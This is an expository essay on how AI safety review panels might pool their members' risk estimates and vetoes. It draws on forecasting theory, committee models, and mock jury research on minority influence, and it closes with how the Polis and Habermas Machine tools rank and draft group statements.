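A panel may also have a third option, which is to order more tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives two thresholds, one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without testing. Suppose one more round of safety tests would add a loss of 0.2 and would show for certain whether the system was dangerous. Testing has a lower expected loss than immediate release once 49 × *q* exceeds 0.2, which happens when *q* is above about 0.4%. If all ten members of a panel say 1%, the panel should order the tests but not a pause. Tests that add so little loss can be justified without a lone warning.

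### Ten estimates, one number

Suppose there is no cheap test, and the panel must pause or release. Nine of its ten assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 20%. To compare their estimates with the 2% threshold, the panel has to pool them into one number.

It could use the median, which for ten estimates is halfway between the fifth and sixth when ranked by size. Here that is 1%. Or it could use the mean, which is (9 × 1% + 20%) / 10, or 2.9%.

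The panel could instead average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 1% means odds of about 0.0101. The panel takes the natural logarithm of each assessor's odds, averages the ten logarithms and converts the result back into a probability. The logarithms are −4.595 for each of the nine assessors who gave 1% and −1.386 for the tenth, who gave 20%. They average −4.274, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.4%.

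Only the mean exceeds 2%, so only a panel that uses the mean will pause. The table shows what happens with other sets of estimates.

| Estimates | Pause above | Median | Mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 2% | 1% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Nine at 3%, one at 0.01% | 2% | 3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Six at 3%, four at 0% | 2% | 3% | 1.8% | 0% |
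| Nine at 99%, one at 80% | 98% | 99% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

In the second row, the tenth assessor is unusually confident that the system is safe. This lowers the mean only slightly, from 1% with ten identical estimates to 0.9%. The lone warner raised it by 1.9 points, a change about 19 times as large.

When estimates are near 1%, a lone warner can move the mean much further than a lone skeptic can, because an estimate of 1% can fall by only one percentage point. On a panel of ten, one person moving from 1% to 100% raises the mean by 9.9 percentage points, while one moving from 1% to zero lowers it by 0.1 points. A lone warner can push the mean above 2% with any estimate over 11% if the other nine say 1%, or over 20% if they say zero.

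A lone assessor who thinks the system is safe has a much harder task. If all ten assessors start at 3%, the panel pauses. If one of them drops to zero, the mean is still 2.7%, and if three do, it is 2.1%. Four have to drop to zero before the panel releases the system. Although the rule is neutrally worded, one person can start a pause, but it takes four to prevent one.

Five of the ten assessors have to change their estimates to shift the median, whether they go higher or lower. If five say 1% and five say 20%, the median is 10.5%, and if five say 3% and five say zero, it is 1.5%. The median gives high and low dissenters the same influence here, but a lone dissenter has none.

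The log-odds average treats very small probabilities differently. On its scale, 0.01% is further from 1% than 20% is, so the reassurer at 0.01% has more influence than the warner at 20%. A lone warner would have to say about 92% to push nine colleagues at 1% past the threshold, while a lone reassurer would have to say about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, to pull nine colleagues at 3% below it. People discussing rare disasters say "one in 2,000" far more readily than "92%", so in practice this method may favor the reassurer.

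### When the mean favors the other side

A swap test checks a pooling method by running it twice on the same material, the second time with the two sides' numbers exchanged, to see whether the second output mirrors the first. All three methods pass when every 1% becomes 99%, every 20% becomes 80% and the threshold of 2% becomes 98%.

A 98% threshold for switching off an AI system makes sense when stopping is the dangerous choice. A hospital might rely on a system to notice when patients are getting worse, and suspect a fault that would only misfile some records. If switching off a working system does 49 times as much harm as leaving a faulty one on, the hospital should switch it off only when the probability of a fault exceeds 98%. Nine assessors are 99% sure of the fault, and the tenth is 80% sure. The mean is 97.1%, so the system stays on. The median and the log-odds average both exceed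 98%, so the hospital would switch it off under either rule.

Under the mean, the lone warner won in the first case and the lone skeptic in the second, so the mean has no built-in preference for caution. It gives more influence to whoever is further from the nearest end of the scale, and when the danger is improbable, that person is the warner. The warner's influence changes the decision only because the threshold is also low. With a threshold of 10%, a mean of 2.9% would not have stopped the release.

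Panel size matters too. If 99 assessors say 1%, the mean stays below 2% even when the hundredth is certain of disaster. A large public consultation that averages estimates therefore protects a lone warner much less than a committee of ten does. Five warners at 25% each would still take the mean over the threshold.

### Which method is right

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the correct pooling method depends on what the estimates represent and on how the assessors' evidence is related. They derived the conditions under which each method gives the true probability and confirmed them by simulation. A panel therefore shouldn't choose the mean just because it wants warnings to count for more.

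The mean is right when each assessor relies on a different theory of how the system will behave, exactly one theory is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one. There is then a 10% chance that the real danger is 20% and a 90% chance that it is 1%, so the overall risk is 2.9%. Someone who thinks experts disagree about AI because they have different theories of how it works has a reason to use the mean.

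However, averaging forecasts can lose information when assessors hold different pieces of evidence about the same case. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither sees a monster. Together they have almost proved that it is under the third bed. The mean of their forecasts gives the third bed only about 50%, while the log-odds method gives it about 95%. An assessor who says 0.01% because she has tested whether the system can give usable weapons instructions is like an expert who has looked under a bed, and the mean barely reflects her evidence.

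Either kind of averaging can also give too little weight to the combined evidence. In another of Neyman's examples, two people try to predict the next flip of a coin whose bias is unknown. Each has seen it land heads once and raised their estimate of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Averaging their estimates gives 2/3, which is right if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the right estimate is 3/4, because they have two pieces of evidence between them.

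When the evidence is fully independent, the right method is to add up each person's shift in log-odds from a shared starting point. Applied to the panel, this can produce almost any answer from the same ten estimates, depending on that starting point. If all ten started at 1%, the nine have learned nothing and only the warner has evidence, so the combined estimate is 20%. If they all started at 5%, each of the nine has found separate evidence of safety, and the combined estimate is about one in 11 million.

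Neither extreme is plausible for a real panel, because ten people who have read the same test report don't have ten independent pieces of evidence. But the comparison shows why a list of probabilities isn't enough. If a tool also recorded each assessor's starting estimate and what changed it, readers could tell whether nine low estimates came from nine separate checks or whether nobody had checked.

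The starting point also matters for extremizing, a standard way to improve averaged forecasts. Averages tend to understate independent evidence, so forecasters often push the average to a more extreme value. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines this as moving estimates below 1/2 closer to zero and estimates above 1/2 closer to one, and shows that, in its model, a small push is more likely to improve a forecast than to worsen it.

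For the panel, doubling the average log-odds in this way turns 1.4% into about 0.02%, which would hide the warning. Neyman instead describes extremizing as moving the estimate away from the shared starting point. If that starting point was 1%, the same doubling raises 1.4% to about 1.9%, almost enough for a pause. Using the first version for rare catastrophes amounts to assuming that the chance of disaster was 50% before anyone looked at the evidence.

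Sometimes the assessors are answering different questions. The warner on the panel in the first section worried about biological weapons, and the other nine may each have examined some other danger, such as attacks on computer networks. In that case, the panel needs the probability that at least one of the ten disasters happens. That probability is at least 20%, the largest single estimate, and about 27% if the dangers are independent. Averaging specialists' estimates of different dangers is a mistake because it understates the total risk.

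In that situation warnings and reassurances are unequal, because showing that one danger is negligible leaves the others in place, while finding a new one adds to the total. The same reasoning applies to the harms of restriction. A pause may delay medical research, weaken a careful company and drive users to a worse product, so a panel that adds up the risks of release but averages the harms of delay biases its calculation toward caution.

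The choice of method matters most when thresholds are far from one half. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two assessors, averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and multiplying odds all agree on whether an event is more likely than not. In their simulation of a choice between releasing an answer and sending it for review, the methods diverged at low and high thresholds. When the two assessors had independent evidence and the threshold was 20%, using the mean raised the avoidable loss from 0.165 to 0.182, about a tenth. When the mean was the right method, multiplying odds led to the greater loss. The simulations assume that each method's user knows how the evidence arose, which a real panel would have to guess.

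### Exaggeration and zeros

All these results assume that people report what they believe. If the panel uses the mean, a member who thinks the danger is 5% and wants a pause has a reason to say 20%, since an honest answer would leave the mean at 1.4%. Her opponents have much less to gain by understating the danger, because they can't go below zero. If everyone is willing to misreport, the mean favors caution even more than the earlier figures suggest.

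Averaging log-odds instead tempts people who think the risk is low to exaggerate. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which examines ways of combining experts' judgments, lists an expert's answer of zero among the problems with this kind of pooling. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero makes the combined probability zero whatever the other experts answer. A quarter of the machine learning researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so averaging the whole sample's log-odds would have produced a combined risk of zero. Designers can replace zeros with some small number, but the result depends on whether they choose one in a thousand or one in a billion.

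An assessor whose estimate is already above the median can't raise the median by going higher, so a lone assessor gains nothing by exaggerating. But this protection also means that the median ignores how strongly the minority disagrees.

Forecasting contests encourage honesty by scoring people against what happens. Neyman explains that under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. This works less well for a panel that decides whether to release AI systems, because if it pauses a release, nobody finds out whether the system would have caused a catastrophe. Some scoring methods handle questions without a known answer by rewarding people for opinions that turn out to be more common than others predicted. But these methods rely on each forecaster wanting a good score more than a particular decision, and a panel member who fears a catastrophe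 probably doesn't.

### Who can release and who can block

So far each estimate has contributed to a shared number. A blocking right works differently, because one person's judgment can settle the matter alone.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme ways of organizing people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, any one decision maker can approve a project, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. A polyarchy therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does.

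Suppose five reviewers each judge whether a system is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can release it, an unsafe system is blocked only when all five judge it correctly, which happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so it is released the other 41%. If all five must agree to release it, an unsafe system is released only when all five are wrong, which happens 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵). But this rule also blocks a safe system whenever at least one reviewer is wrong, which happens 41% of the time.

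| Votes needed to release, out of five | Chance of releasing an unsafe system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz studied how much agreement a committee should require, given the trade-off between these two errors. Even if a missed catastrophe is 49 times as bad as a needless pause, a simple majority of these five reviewers gives the lowest expected loss when between about 0.2% and 16% of the systems they review are unsafe. Giving each reviewer a veto is best only if about 94% or more are unsafe, because a majority already catches nearly every unsafe system and individual vetoes mostly add false alarms.

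The case for a veto is much stronger when reviewers tend to overlook danger. If each of the five misses half of all unsafe systems but wrongly flags only 10% of safe ones, a majority vote lets half of the unsafe systems through. Requiring unanimous approval then has the lowest expected cost once about 4% of systems are unsafe. Anyone who supports a warner's veto because catastrophes are very harmful should therefore also be able to argue that most reviewers would miss one.

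The figure of 0.001% depends heavily on reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will approve an unsafe system 10% of the time, whether release requires one vote or five. Even if they share their mistakes only half the time, a unanimity rule will approve about 5% of unsafe systems. Anthropic's requirement that both its board and its trust approve certain decisions is a small hierarchy of this kind. With independent errors of 10%, two such bodies would approve 1% of unsafe proposals and block 19% of safe ones, but if both read the same report, their errors are unlikely to be independent.

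Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, reached a similar result with a different model. Any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each estimates the action's value to the world with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the most optimistic person's estimate is positive, which happens too often even though nobody is biased or selfish. If the harm from the action equals the typical size of the errors, the chance that at least one person in a group of four acts is about 50%.

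As a remedy, they propose that people in this position act as if the group had decided together, for instance by accepting a majority vote. They point out that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, so a single extreme opinion can't determine the result. They sum up one version of the remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". That version fits a tool that records or displays dissent without giving dissenters the power to block.

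They also suggest that people ask what it would mean if their own vote were decisive. Suppose 10% of systems are unsafe and one of the five reviewers, all equally reliable, is the only one to object. She is right only if her four colleagues all made independent mistakes. Given the votes, the chance of that is about one in 6,600, far below the 2% threshold. A reviewer who alone supports release is more likely to be right, because most systems are safe, but her chance is still only about one in 82. A 2% threshold requires 98% confidence that a system is safe before release.

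The calculation seriously weakens the idea that a lone warning deserves weight merely because it is a minority view. But it assumes that the objector knows no more than anyone else. If she is the panel's only biologist and the danger is biological, her colleagues' votes are little evidence of whether she is right. Votes alone don't show whether an objector knows more than her colleagues, so the case for listening to her depends on her reasons.

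History gives another reason for doubt. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many advances came from people who defied their peers, and that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. They suggest that such successes may be more memorable than failures. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Both sides rely on selected examples, and neither counts how often lone actors were right.

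### The default decides whom a veto protects

In the five-reviewer examples, a veto favored caution because a blocked system stayed off the market. Suppose the same five people, with the same error rates, now vote on a proposal to require outside tests before any release. All five must agree to adopt it, and otherwise companies carry on as before.

When a rule is needed, there is now a 41% chance that at least one reviewer mistakenly objects and defeats it. The reviewers adopt a needless rule only if all five are wrong, which happens 0.001% of the time. The procedure and the reviewers are the same as when the question was whether to release a system, but the default has changed, so the veto now protects a lone opponent of regulation instead of a lone warner.

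Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as the same problem in reverse. When any member of a group can spoil a joint effort, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone, and too few worthwhile efforts succeed. Their examples include treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them, and the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If an international agreement to slow AI development needed every country's consent, the country least worried about AI could block it, however many others wanted it.

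Stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a dangerous job, favors caution because the work stays halted until somebody resolves the objection. If the work resumed automatically after an hour, the same power would offer much less protection.

Expiry dates can also reverse the effect of a veto. Suppose the five reviewers adopt the testing requirement. If it stays in force until all five vote to repeal it, one supporter can keep it indefinitely, but if it lapses after two years unless all five vote to renew it, one opponent can end it. Giving "any dissenting member" a veto over changes to AI policy can therefore help a minority that supports a restriction or one that opposes it, depending on whether the restriction continues or ends when the members fail to agree.

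## Experiments on human groups: when a cautious minority has more influence

In the calculations about averages and vetoes, each member's opinion is fixed. But people in real groups talk before they decide, and a minority can win by changing minds. Jury research provides the closest controlled test of whether cautious minorities do this more easily than other minorities.

In a mock jury experiment, volunteers read, hear or watch a simulated trial and then deliberate as jurors would. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999, 136 of which used mock juries. Mock juries let researchers give every group the same evidence and study the discussion directly. Researchers can rarely observe real juries deliberating, because the US federal government and most states banned access to the jury room after researchers taped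 several deliberations in 1955.

An acquittal is cautious only in the narrow sense that it avoids convicting an innocent person, which the law treats as a worse error than freeing a dangerous one. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under the threshold formula, that ratio requires jurors to be about 91% sure of guilt before convicting.

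If a panel regards wrongly releasing an AI system as the worse error, a vote to hold the system back therefore corresponds to a vote to acquit. If the panel instead presumes that a system is safe until proven otherwise, a vote to release it corresponds to a vote to acquit.

### Equal factions, unequal results

By the early 1980s, researchers had often noticed that mock juries convicted less often than their members' first votes would suggest. In *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof* (MacCoun, 1984), 321 students followed a 38-minute simulated trial for car theft. They voted privately, and nearly all then discussed the case in groups of two to four. The evidence was designed to be close, and 52.6% of the students voted guilty before discussion. But only 30% of the 87 groups convicted, while 47% acquitted and 23% reached no verdict.

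The table shows what happened in the four-person juries whose members disagreed at the start. Another seven began unanimous and stayed that way.

| First votes | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 guilty, 3 not guilty | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 guilty, 2 not guilty | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 guilty, 1 not guilty | 26 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

Evenly divided juries acquitted more than twice as often as they convicted. Lone jurors on either side rarely won. Those who favored acquittal got their verdict in 4 of 26 juries, and those who favored conviction got theirs in 2 of 12.

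The majority failed to get its verdict more often when the lone dissenter favored acquittal. Juries with a lone vote for acquittal failed to convict in 16 of 26 cases, and in 12 of those they never reached a verdict. Juries with a lone vote for conviction failed to acquit in only 4 of 12. In a real court, a jury that can't agree leaves the defendant unconvicted, and the case often ends there. Deadlock therefore helps the defense, just as it helps someone warning about an AI system if the system stays unreleased until the group reaches a decision.

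These counts are so small that if the two sides were equally persuasive, ten verdicts would still split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. Deadlock was also far more common than among real juries, about 5% of which fail to agree. Some of MacCoun's groups apparently gave up early and waited for the remaining time to pass.

Larger factions show a similar pattern. Devine and colleagues describe a mock jury experiment in which two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction.

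### Does the standard of proof create the advantage?

Criminal juries must acquit unless they are sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who favors acquittal therefore only has to persuade the others of one reasonable doubt, while a juror who favors conviction has to answer every serious doubt raised. Civil cases usually use a lower standard, the preponderance of the evidence, under which the side with the weightier evidence wins. If the criminal standard gives the acquittal side its advantage, that advantage should disappear under the civil standard.

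MacCoun tested this by giving groups the same trial, some with the criminal standard and others with the civil one. Evenly divided juries acquitted five times and convicted once under the criminal standard, and acquitted twice and convicted twice under the civil standard. This is the predicted pattern, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The results for lone jurors who favored acquittal were the opposite of the prediction, since none of the seven under the criminal standard won, compared with 4 of 19 under the civil standard. The dissertation's results therefore did not support the explanation, although there were too few juries to rule it out.

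Four years later, MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, returned to the question with a new experiment and a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier experiments. The meta-analysis confirmed that factions for acquittal tend to beat equally large factions for conviction. In the new experiment, the acquittal side had this advantage under the criminal standard of proof, but the two sides were equally influential under the civil standard.

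This is the best evidence that the burden of proof, rather than general sympathy for defendants, gives one side more influence. Jurors under both standards had the same right to speak, and the only difference was what they were told to do with their doubts.

Kerr, Robert Atkin and others ran an earlier experiment, in 1976, that is harder to interpret. They varied how strictly the judge defined reasonable doubt. MacCoun reports that 46% of verdicts were guilty before deliberation and 35% afterwards under a strict definition. The figures were 60% and 62% with a lax definition, and 51% and 57% with no definition. Discussion made the verdicts more lenient only under the strict definition. But that definition had already put the supporters of conviction in the minority, so discussion may have strengthened whichever side was ahead.

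A standard of proof can also fail to change how much certainty people demand. MacCoun estimated the students' own thresholds for conviction in several ways, and the averages ranged from 49% to 69%, far below Blackstone's 91%. Only one method showed a reliable difference between the two standards, and it was small (56% under the criminal standard and 52% under the civil one).

Quantifying how much worse one error is than the other may work better. In 1979 Stuart Nagel gave mock jurors in a rape case different instructions, asked them how bad each kind of wrong verdict would be, and calculated their thresholds for conviction from the answers.

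| Instruction | Men's threshold | Women's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| "Beyond a reasonable doubt" | 75% | 60% |
| At least 90% probability of guilt | 80% | 75% |
| Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio | 90% | 90% |

Blackstone's ratio had the largest effect and removed the gap between men and women. However, MacCoun notes that jurors who had just heard a ratio of ten to one could copy it into their ratings, so the result may partly reflect how Nagel measured thresholds. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that telling an AI panel to "err on the side of caution" would change its decisions much. An instruction to treat a missed catastrophe as 49 times worse than a needless pause would at least give everyone the same threshold to argue about.

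### Juries in real courtrooms

On real juries, the minority on the first vote seldom wins. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the juries' first votes. Only 7 of 146 initial minorities prevailed, or about 5%. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a film, which brings out a picture that is already there. According to Devine and colleagues, later studies have repeatedly confirmed that the first majority nearly always gets its verdict.

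Those minorities had more power than most tools that preserve dissent would give them. They could argue their case to everyone who would decide it, and where the law required unanimity, a single juror could prevent a verdict. Yet they persuaded their colleagues far less often than the lone dissenters in the invented example in the first section, who reversed one decision in five. If 90 of 100 dissenters are warners and each has a one-in-twenty chance of success, second hearings reduce the number of releases from 90 to about 86. With a one-in-five chance, the number would fall to 74.

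The figure suggests that a minority's right to be heard, even by people who must listen, won't often reverse a decision. It doesn't show that jurors ignored good arguments, because most majorities presumably formed where the evidence pointed, and in those cases an initial minority should usually lose. The interviews also relied on jurors' memories of how they and others had first voted.

Real juries look lenient compared with judges. In Kalven and Zeisel's study of about 3,500 trials, the judge and jury favored the same verdict in 78%. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% and more severe in 3%. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* replicated part of this study with more than 300 trials and found a similar imbalance. However, jurors might demand more proof than judges even before they deliberate, so this comparison can't show that acquittal factions are more persuasive.

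A more direct test went against the laboratory results. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) examined 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Mock jury research suggests that a jury without a two-thirds majority on its first vote will usually acquit or deadlock. In these trials, 75% of such juries convicted. A handful of other studies of real juries also found either no advantage for acquittal or an advantage for conviction.

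In response, Kerr and MacCoun (2012) argued in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* that the way researchers had coded these data probably hid some of the acquittal side's advantage. When they corrected for this in three of the field studies, they found the advantage, but it was smaller than in mock juries. Both had helped establish the effect, so a reanalysis by someone else would be more convincing.

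Their explanation for the smaller effect is plausible, though. Experimenters choose cases with balanced evidence, while the evidence in a typical real trial is more lopsided. When the evidence is overwhelming, an instruction about how to treat doubt makes little difference. This suggests that a burden of proof would affect AI panels more when test results are ambiguous than when a system has plainly passed or failed.

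### Risky shifts and cautious shifts

Another line of research began in 1961, when James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked people to advise characters facing dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid but uncertain one. They stated the lowest odds of success at which the gamble was worth taking. Groups accepted lower odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand, and psychologists named this the risky shift. They later found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious.

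Both effects are now usually called group polarization, because discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. MacCoun describes a 1978 experiment in which Robert Bray and Audrey Noble found the same pattern in six-person mock juries, each made up of people who scored either high or low for authoritarian attitudes. Before discussing a murder case, the low scorers recommended an average sentence of 38 years and the high scorers 56. Afterwards the averages were 29 and 68 years, so the gap had more than doubled.

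In 1976 David Myers and Martin Kaplan showed that discussion itself made mock jurors' judgments more extreme. They gave mock juries eight traffic cases, four with strong evidence of guilt and four with weak evidence. Each jury discussed two cases of each kind, and its members judged the other four privately. Their judgments became more extreme only in the cases they discussed.

One explanation is that jurors average their initial impression with the evidence they hear, which requires no pressure to conform. Suppose a juror's initial impression scores 1 on a scale of guilt and one piece of evidence scores 6. The juror's view is then 3.5. If a colleague mentions another piece of evidence that also scores 6, the average rises to 4.3, and a third piece raises it to 4.75. The added facts point no more strongly to guilt than the first, but they keep moving the juror's view because the initial impression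 becomes a smaller part of the average.

Kaplan tested this idea in 1977 by replacing discussion with notes that jurors believed came from one another. He had written the notes, so he controlled which arguments each juror received. When the notes contained the same mix of arguments for and against guilt as the juror's own, the juror's judgment became more extreme.

If this explanation is right, a tool that shows people the minority's arguments should weaken polarization, because it changes the mix of arguments they encounter. The tool would make the group more cautious than it would otherwise have become in a company where most people favor release, but less cautious at a meeting of people who already fear catastrophe.

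Some amplification happens without anyone changing their mind. *Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) estimates the chance of a guilty verdict by surveying people's verdict preferences, calculating how juries drawn from that population would first vote, and applying a model of deliberation. If 41% of potential jurors favor guilt, the estimated chance of a guilty verdict is 19%, and if 35% do, it is 11%.

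Most of this drop comes from drawing jurors at random. If 41% of a population favors guilt, a random jury of twelve will start with a majority for guilt only about 18% of the time, and the initial majority usually decides the verdict. The same arithmetic would apply to citizens' panels on AI. If 41% of the public wanted a moratorium, far fewer than 41% of panels would recommend one. Supporters of faster development would be at the same disadvantage if they were the 41%.

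Polarization alone can't explain why MacCoun's juries became more lenient, because their members leaned slightly toward guilt before the discussion and toward acquittal after it. He suggests that discussion starts to push a group toward conviction only at some point above an even split. A burden of proof could produce this effect by moving that point. A group that leaned slightly toward release might then drift toward holding the system back if it were told to require strong proof of safety.

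But groups don't always move in the defendant's favor. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, report that deliberation in civil cases seems to increase the amount a jury awards. In the experiment in *The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making*, groups also settled on higher awards than individuals did. Choosing an award differs from deciding guilt, but these results are evidence against the idea that discussion generally makes people more lenient.

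Discussion can also amplify considerations that should have no influence. MacCoun showed some students a photograph of an attractive defendant and others a photograph of an unattractive one. The students' private verdicts before deliberation hardly differed, but 39% of groups convicted the unattractive defendant and 21% convicted the attractive one. He suggests that appearance might have served as a tie-breaker when the evidence was unclear.

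In other experiments, deliberation reduced such biases. In 1978 Kaplan and Lynn Miller had lawyers or other participants in a trial act obnoxiously, which affected jurors' first judgments but not their judgments after deliberation. An AI panel might give the benefit of the doubt to a company it likes, or deliberation might stop it from doing so. The jury research doesn't show which is more likely.

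### Applying the results to AI panels

Suppose only one member of the ten-member panel warns against release, and the panel's instructions allow release only if safety is beyond reasonable doubt. She then needs to show only that a serious doubt remains, and her colleagues have to answer it. If the instructions instead allow refusal only when someone has proved the danger, she has to supply the proof. That second instruction would help a lone defender of release on a panel where the other nine members want to refuse, just as the first helps the lone opponent of release.

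Giving all members equal time to speak and recording everything they say would not remove that difference. If the 1988 result holds outside mock trials, a tool that only records or displays dissent should help both sides about equally, and most of any advantage for one side should come from the burden of proof. Applying the courtroom's presumption of innocence to AI systems would help the opponents of caution.

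But a judge gives jurors their burden of proof, while members of an AI panel may write their own instructions or argue about how to read them. A majority that wants to release a system could then adopt a standard that makes release easy to defend, and a majority that wants a pause could adopt one that makes a pause easy to defend. Either standard could weaken the minority before anyone discussed the evidence.

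Criminal jurors also choose between only two verdicts, unless they fail to agree. An AI panel usually has options in between, such as more tests or a staged release. A dissenter who would never persuade nine colleagues to cancel a release might persuade them to delay it by two weeks. The 5% success rate of initial minorities on juries therefore probably understates how often dissenters on an AI panel could win a concession, and it is weak evidence of which side would win more.

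Courts question potential jurors and try to exclude those with a personal stake in the case. AI panels may include employees who own shares in the company, or campaigners whose organizations depend on the issue. These members may arrive with prepared arguments and keep to them whatever the others say. If one side can pay for far more research and advocacy than the other, it could supply most of the arguments the group hears, and Kaplan's notes suggest that this would matter even if every member listened fairly.

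Mock jurors also have little reason to worry about their reputations, since they usually meet only once, whereas a company's safety panel may meet every few months for years. A panel member who warns about every release may lose credibility when nothing visibly goes wrong, and the others might listen carefully to an objection from someone who approved the previous nine systems.

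## Tests of AI tools for deliberation and summary

Jurors hear a dissenting colleague directly, but on a panel that uses AI tools, software may choose which opinions members see first or rewrite an argument before anyone reads it. A designer can use either step to help a minority, but either can also introduce unintended bias. Polis ranks the statements participants write, while the Habermas Machine drafts new ones for them.

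### How Polis scores a statement

Participants in a Polis conversation write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software puts the votes in a grid, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then places the participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike appear close together, and divides them into clusters. Because the software uses only the votes, it may miss the reasoning behind them, as Tessler and colleagues point out.

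Polis then looks for statements that have support in every cluster. Let *A* be the number of people in a cluster who agree with a statement, and *V* the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The cluster's smoothed agreement rate is

(*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2).

The smoothing stops a few early votes from counting too heavily. If a cluster's only vote so far is against, its rate is 1/3 instead of zero. Multiplying the rates of all the clusters gives the group-informed consensus score.

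Suppose 100 people vote on AI policy and the software finds clusters of 90 and 10. In the large cluster, 82 people agree with the statement "Companies should pause AI development", and in the small cluster only one person does. The statement has 83% support, but its score is 83/92 × 2/12, or 0.15. A proposal to publish safety tests, which 60% of each cluster supports, scores more than twice as high.

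| Statement | Agree in cluster of 90 | Agree in cluster of 10 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should pause | 82 | 1 | 83% | 0.15 |
| Companies should publish safety tests | 54 | 6 | 60% | 0.35 |
| Companies should not pause | 8 | 9 | 17% | 0.08 |
| Companies should pause, if opponents are spread across both clusters | 75 | 8 | 83% | 0.62 |

If the large cluster opposed a pause and the small one favored it, with the numbers unchanged, "should not pause" would score 0.15 and "should pause" 0.08. Swapping the sides only swaps the scores, so the formula passes the swap test. In both versions, the small cluster can keep the majority's statement low on the list, but its own statement ranks even lower. If the organizers act only on high-scoring statements, they will act on neither, and the default will stay in place.

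The last row of the table shows a limit to this protection. The same 17 people oppose a pause, but they no longer vote as a separate cluster, and the score for a pause rises from 0.15 to 0.62. Clusters depend on votes about every topic in the conversation. The pause campaigner Holly Elmore and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, who both signed the statement against Anthropic, might land in the same cluster, where any disagreement about a pause would have little effect on the score. One person giving a warning among 100 people also has almost no effect on the score. Polis therefore protects minorities that vote together, which gives an organized campaign on either side an advantage over scattered individuals.

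### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine works from written opinions instead of votes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 people in Britain, who mostly worked in groups of five.

Each group member first writes a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's paragraph. The system then combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a method that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

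The members rank a few of the drafts themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. In three rounds of experiments, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time.

Tessler and colleagues measured each side's influence on the wording with software that places text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with a proposal. If the minority's average opinion is at 0 and the majority's is at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The minority's average weight in the first statements was 0.29, which matched its average share of the group, 29%. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. They suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, so the minority had more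 to criticize, and the revision moved toward the minority's view.

This is a second way to protect a minority without naming a side. If four members want to release an AI system and one objects, her critique should move the statement toward caution, and a lone supporter's critique should move it toward release. But 0.36 is an average over a wide range of political questions, so it could be the same even if critiques that warn of danger had twice the effect of critiques that offer reassurance.

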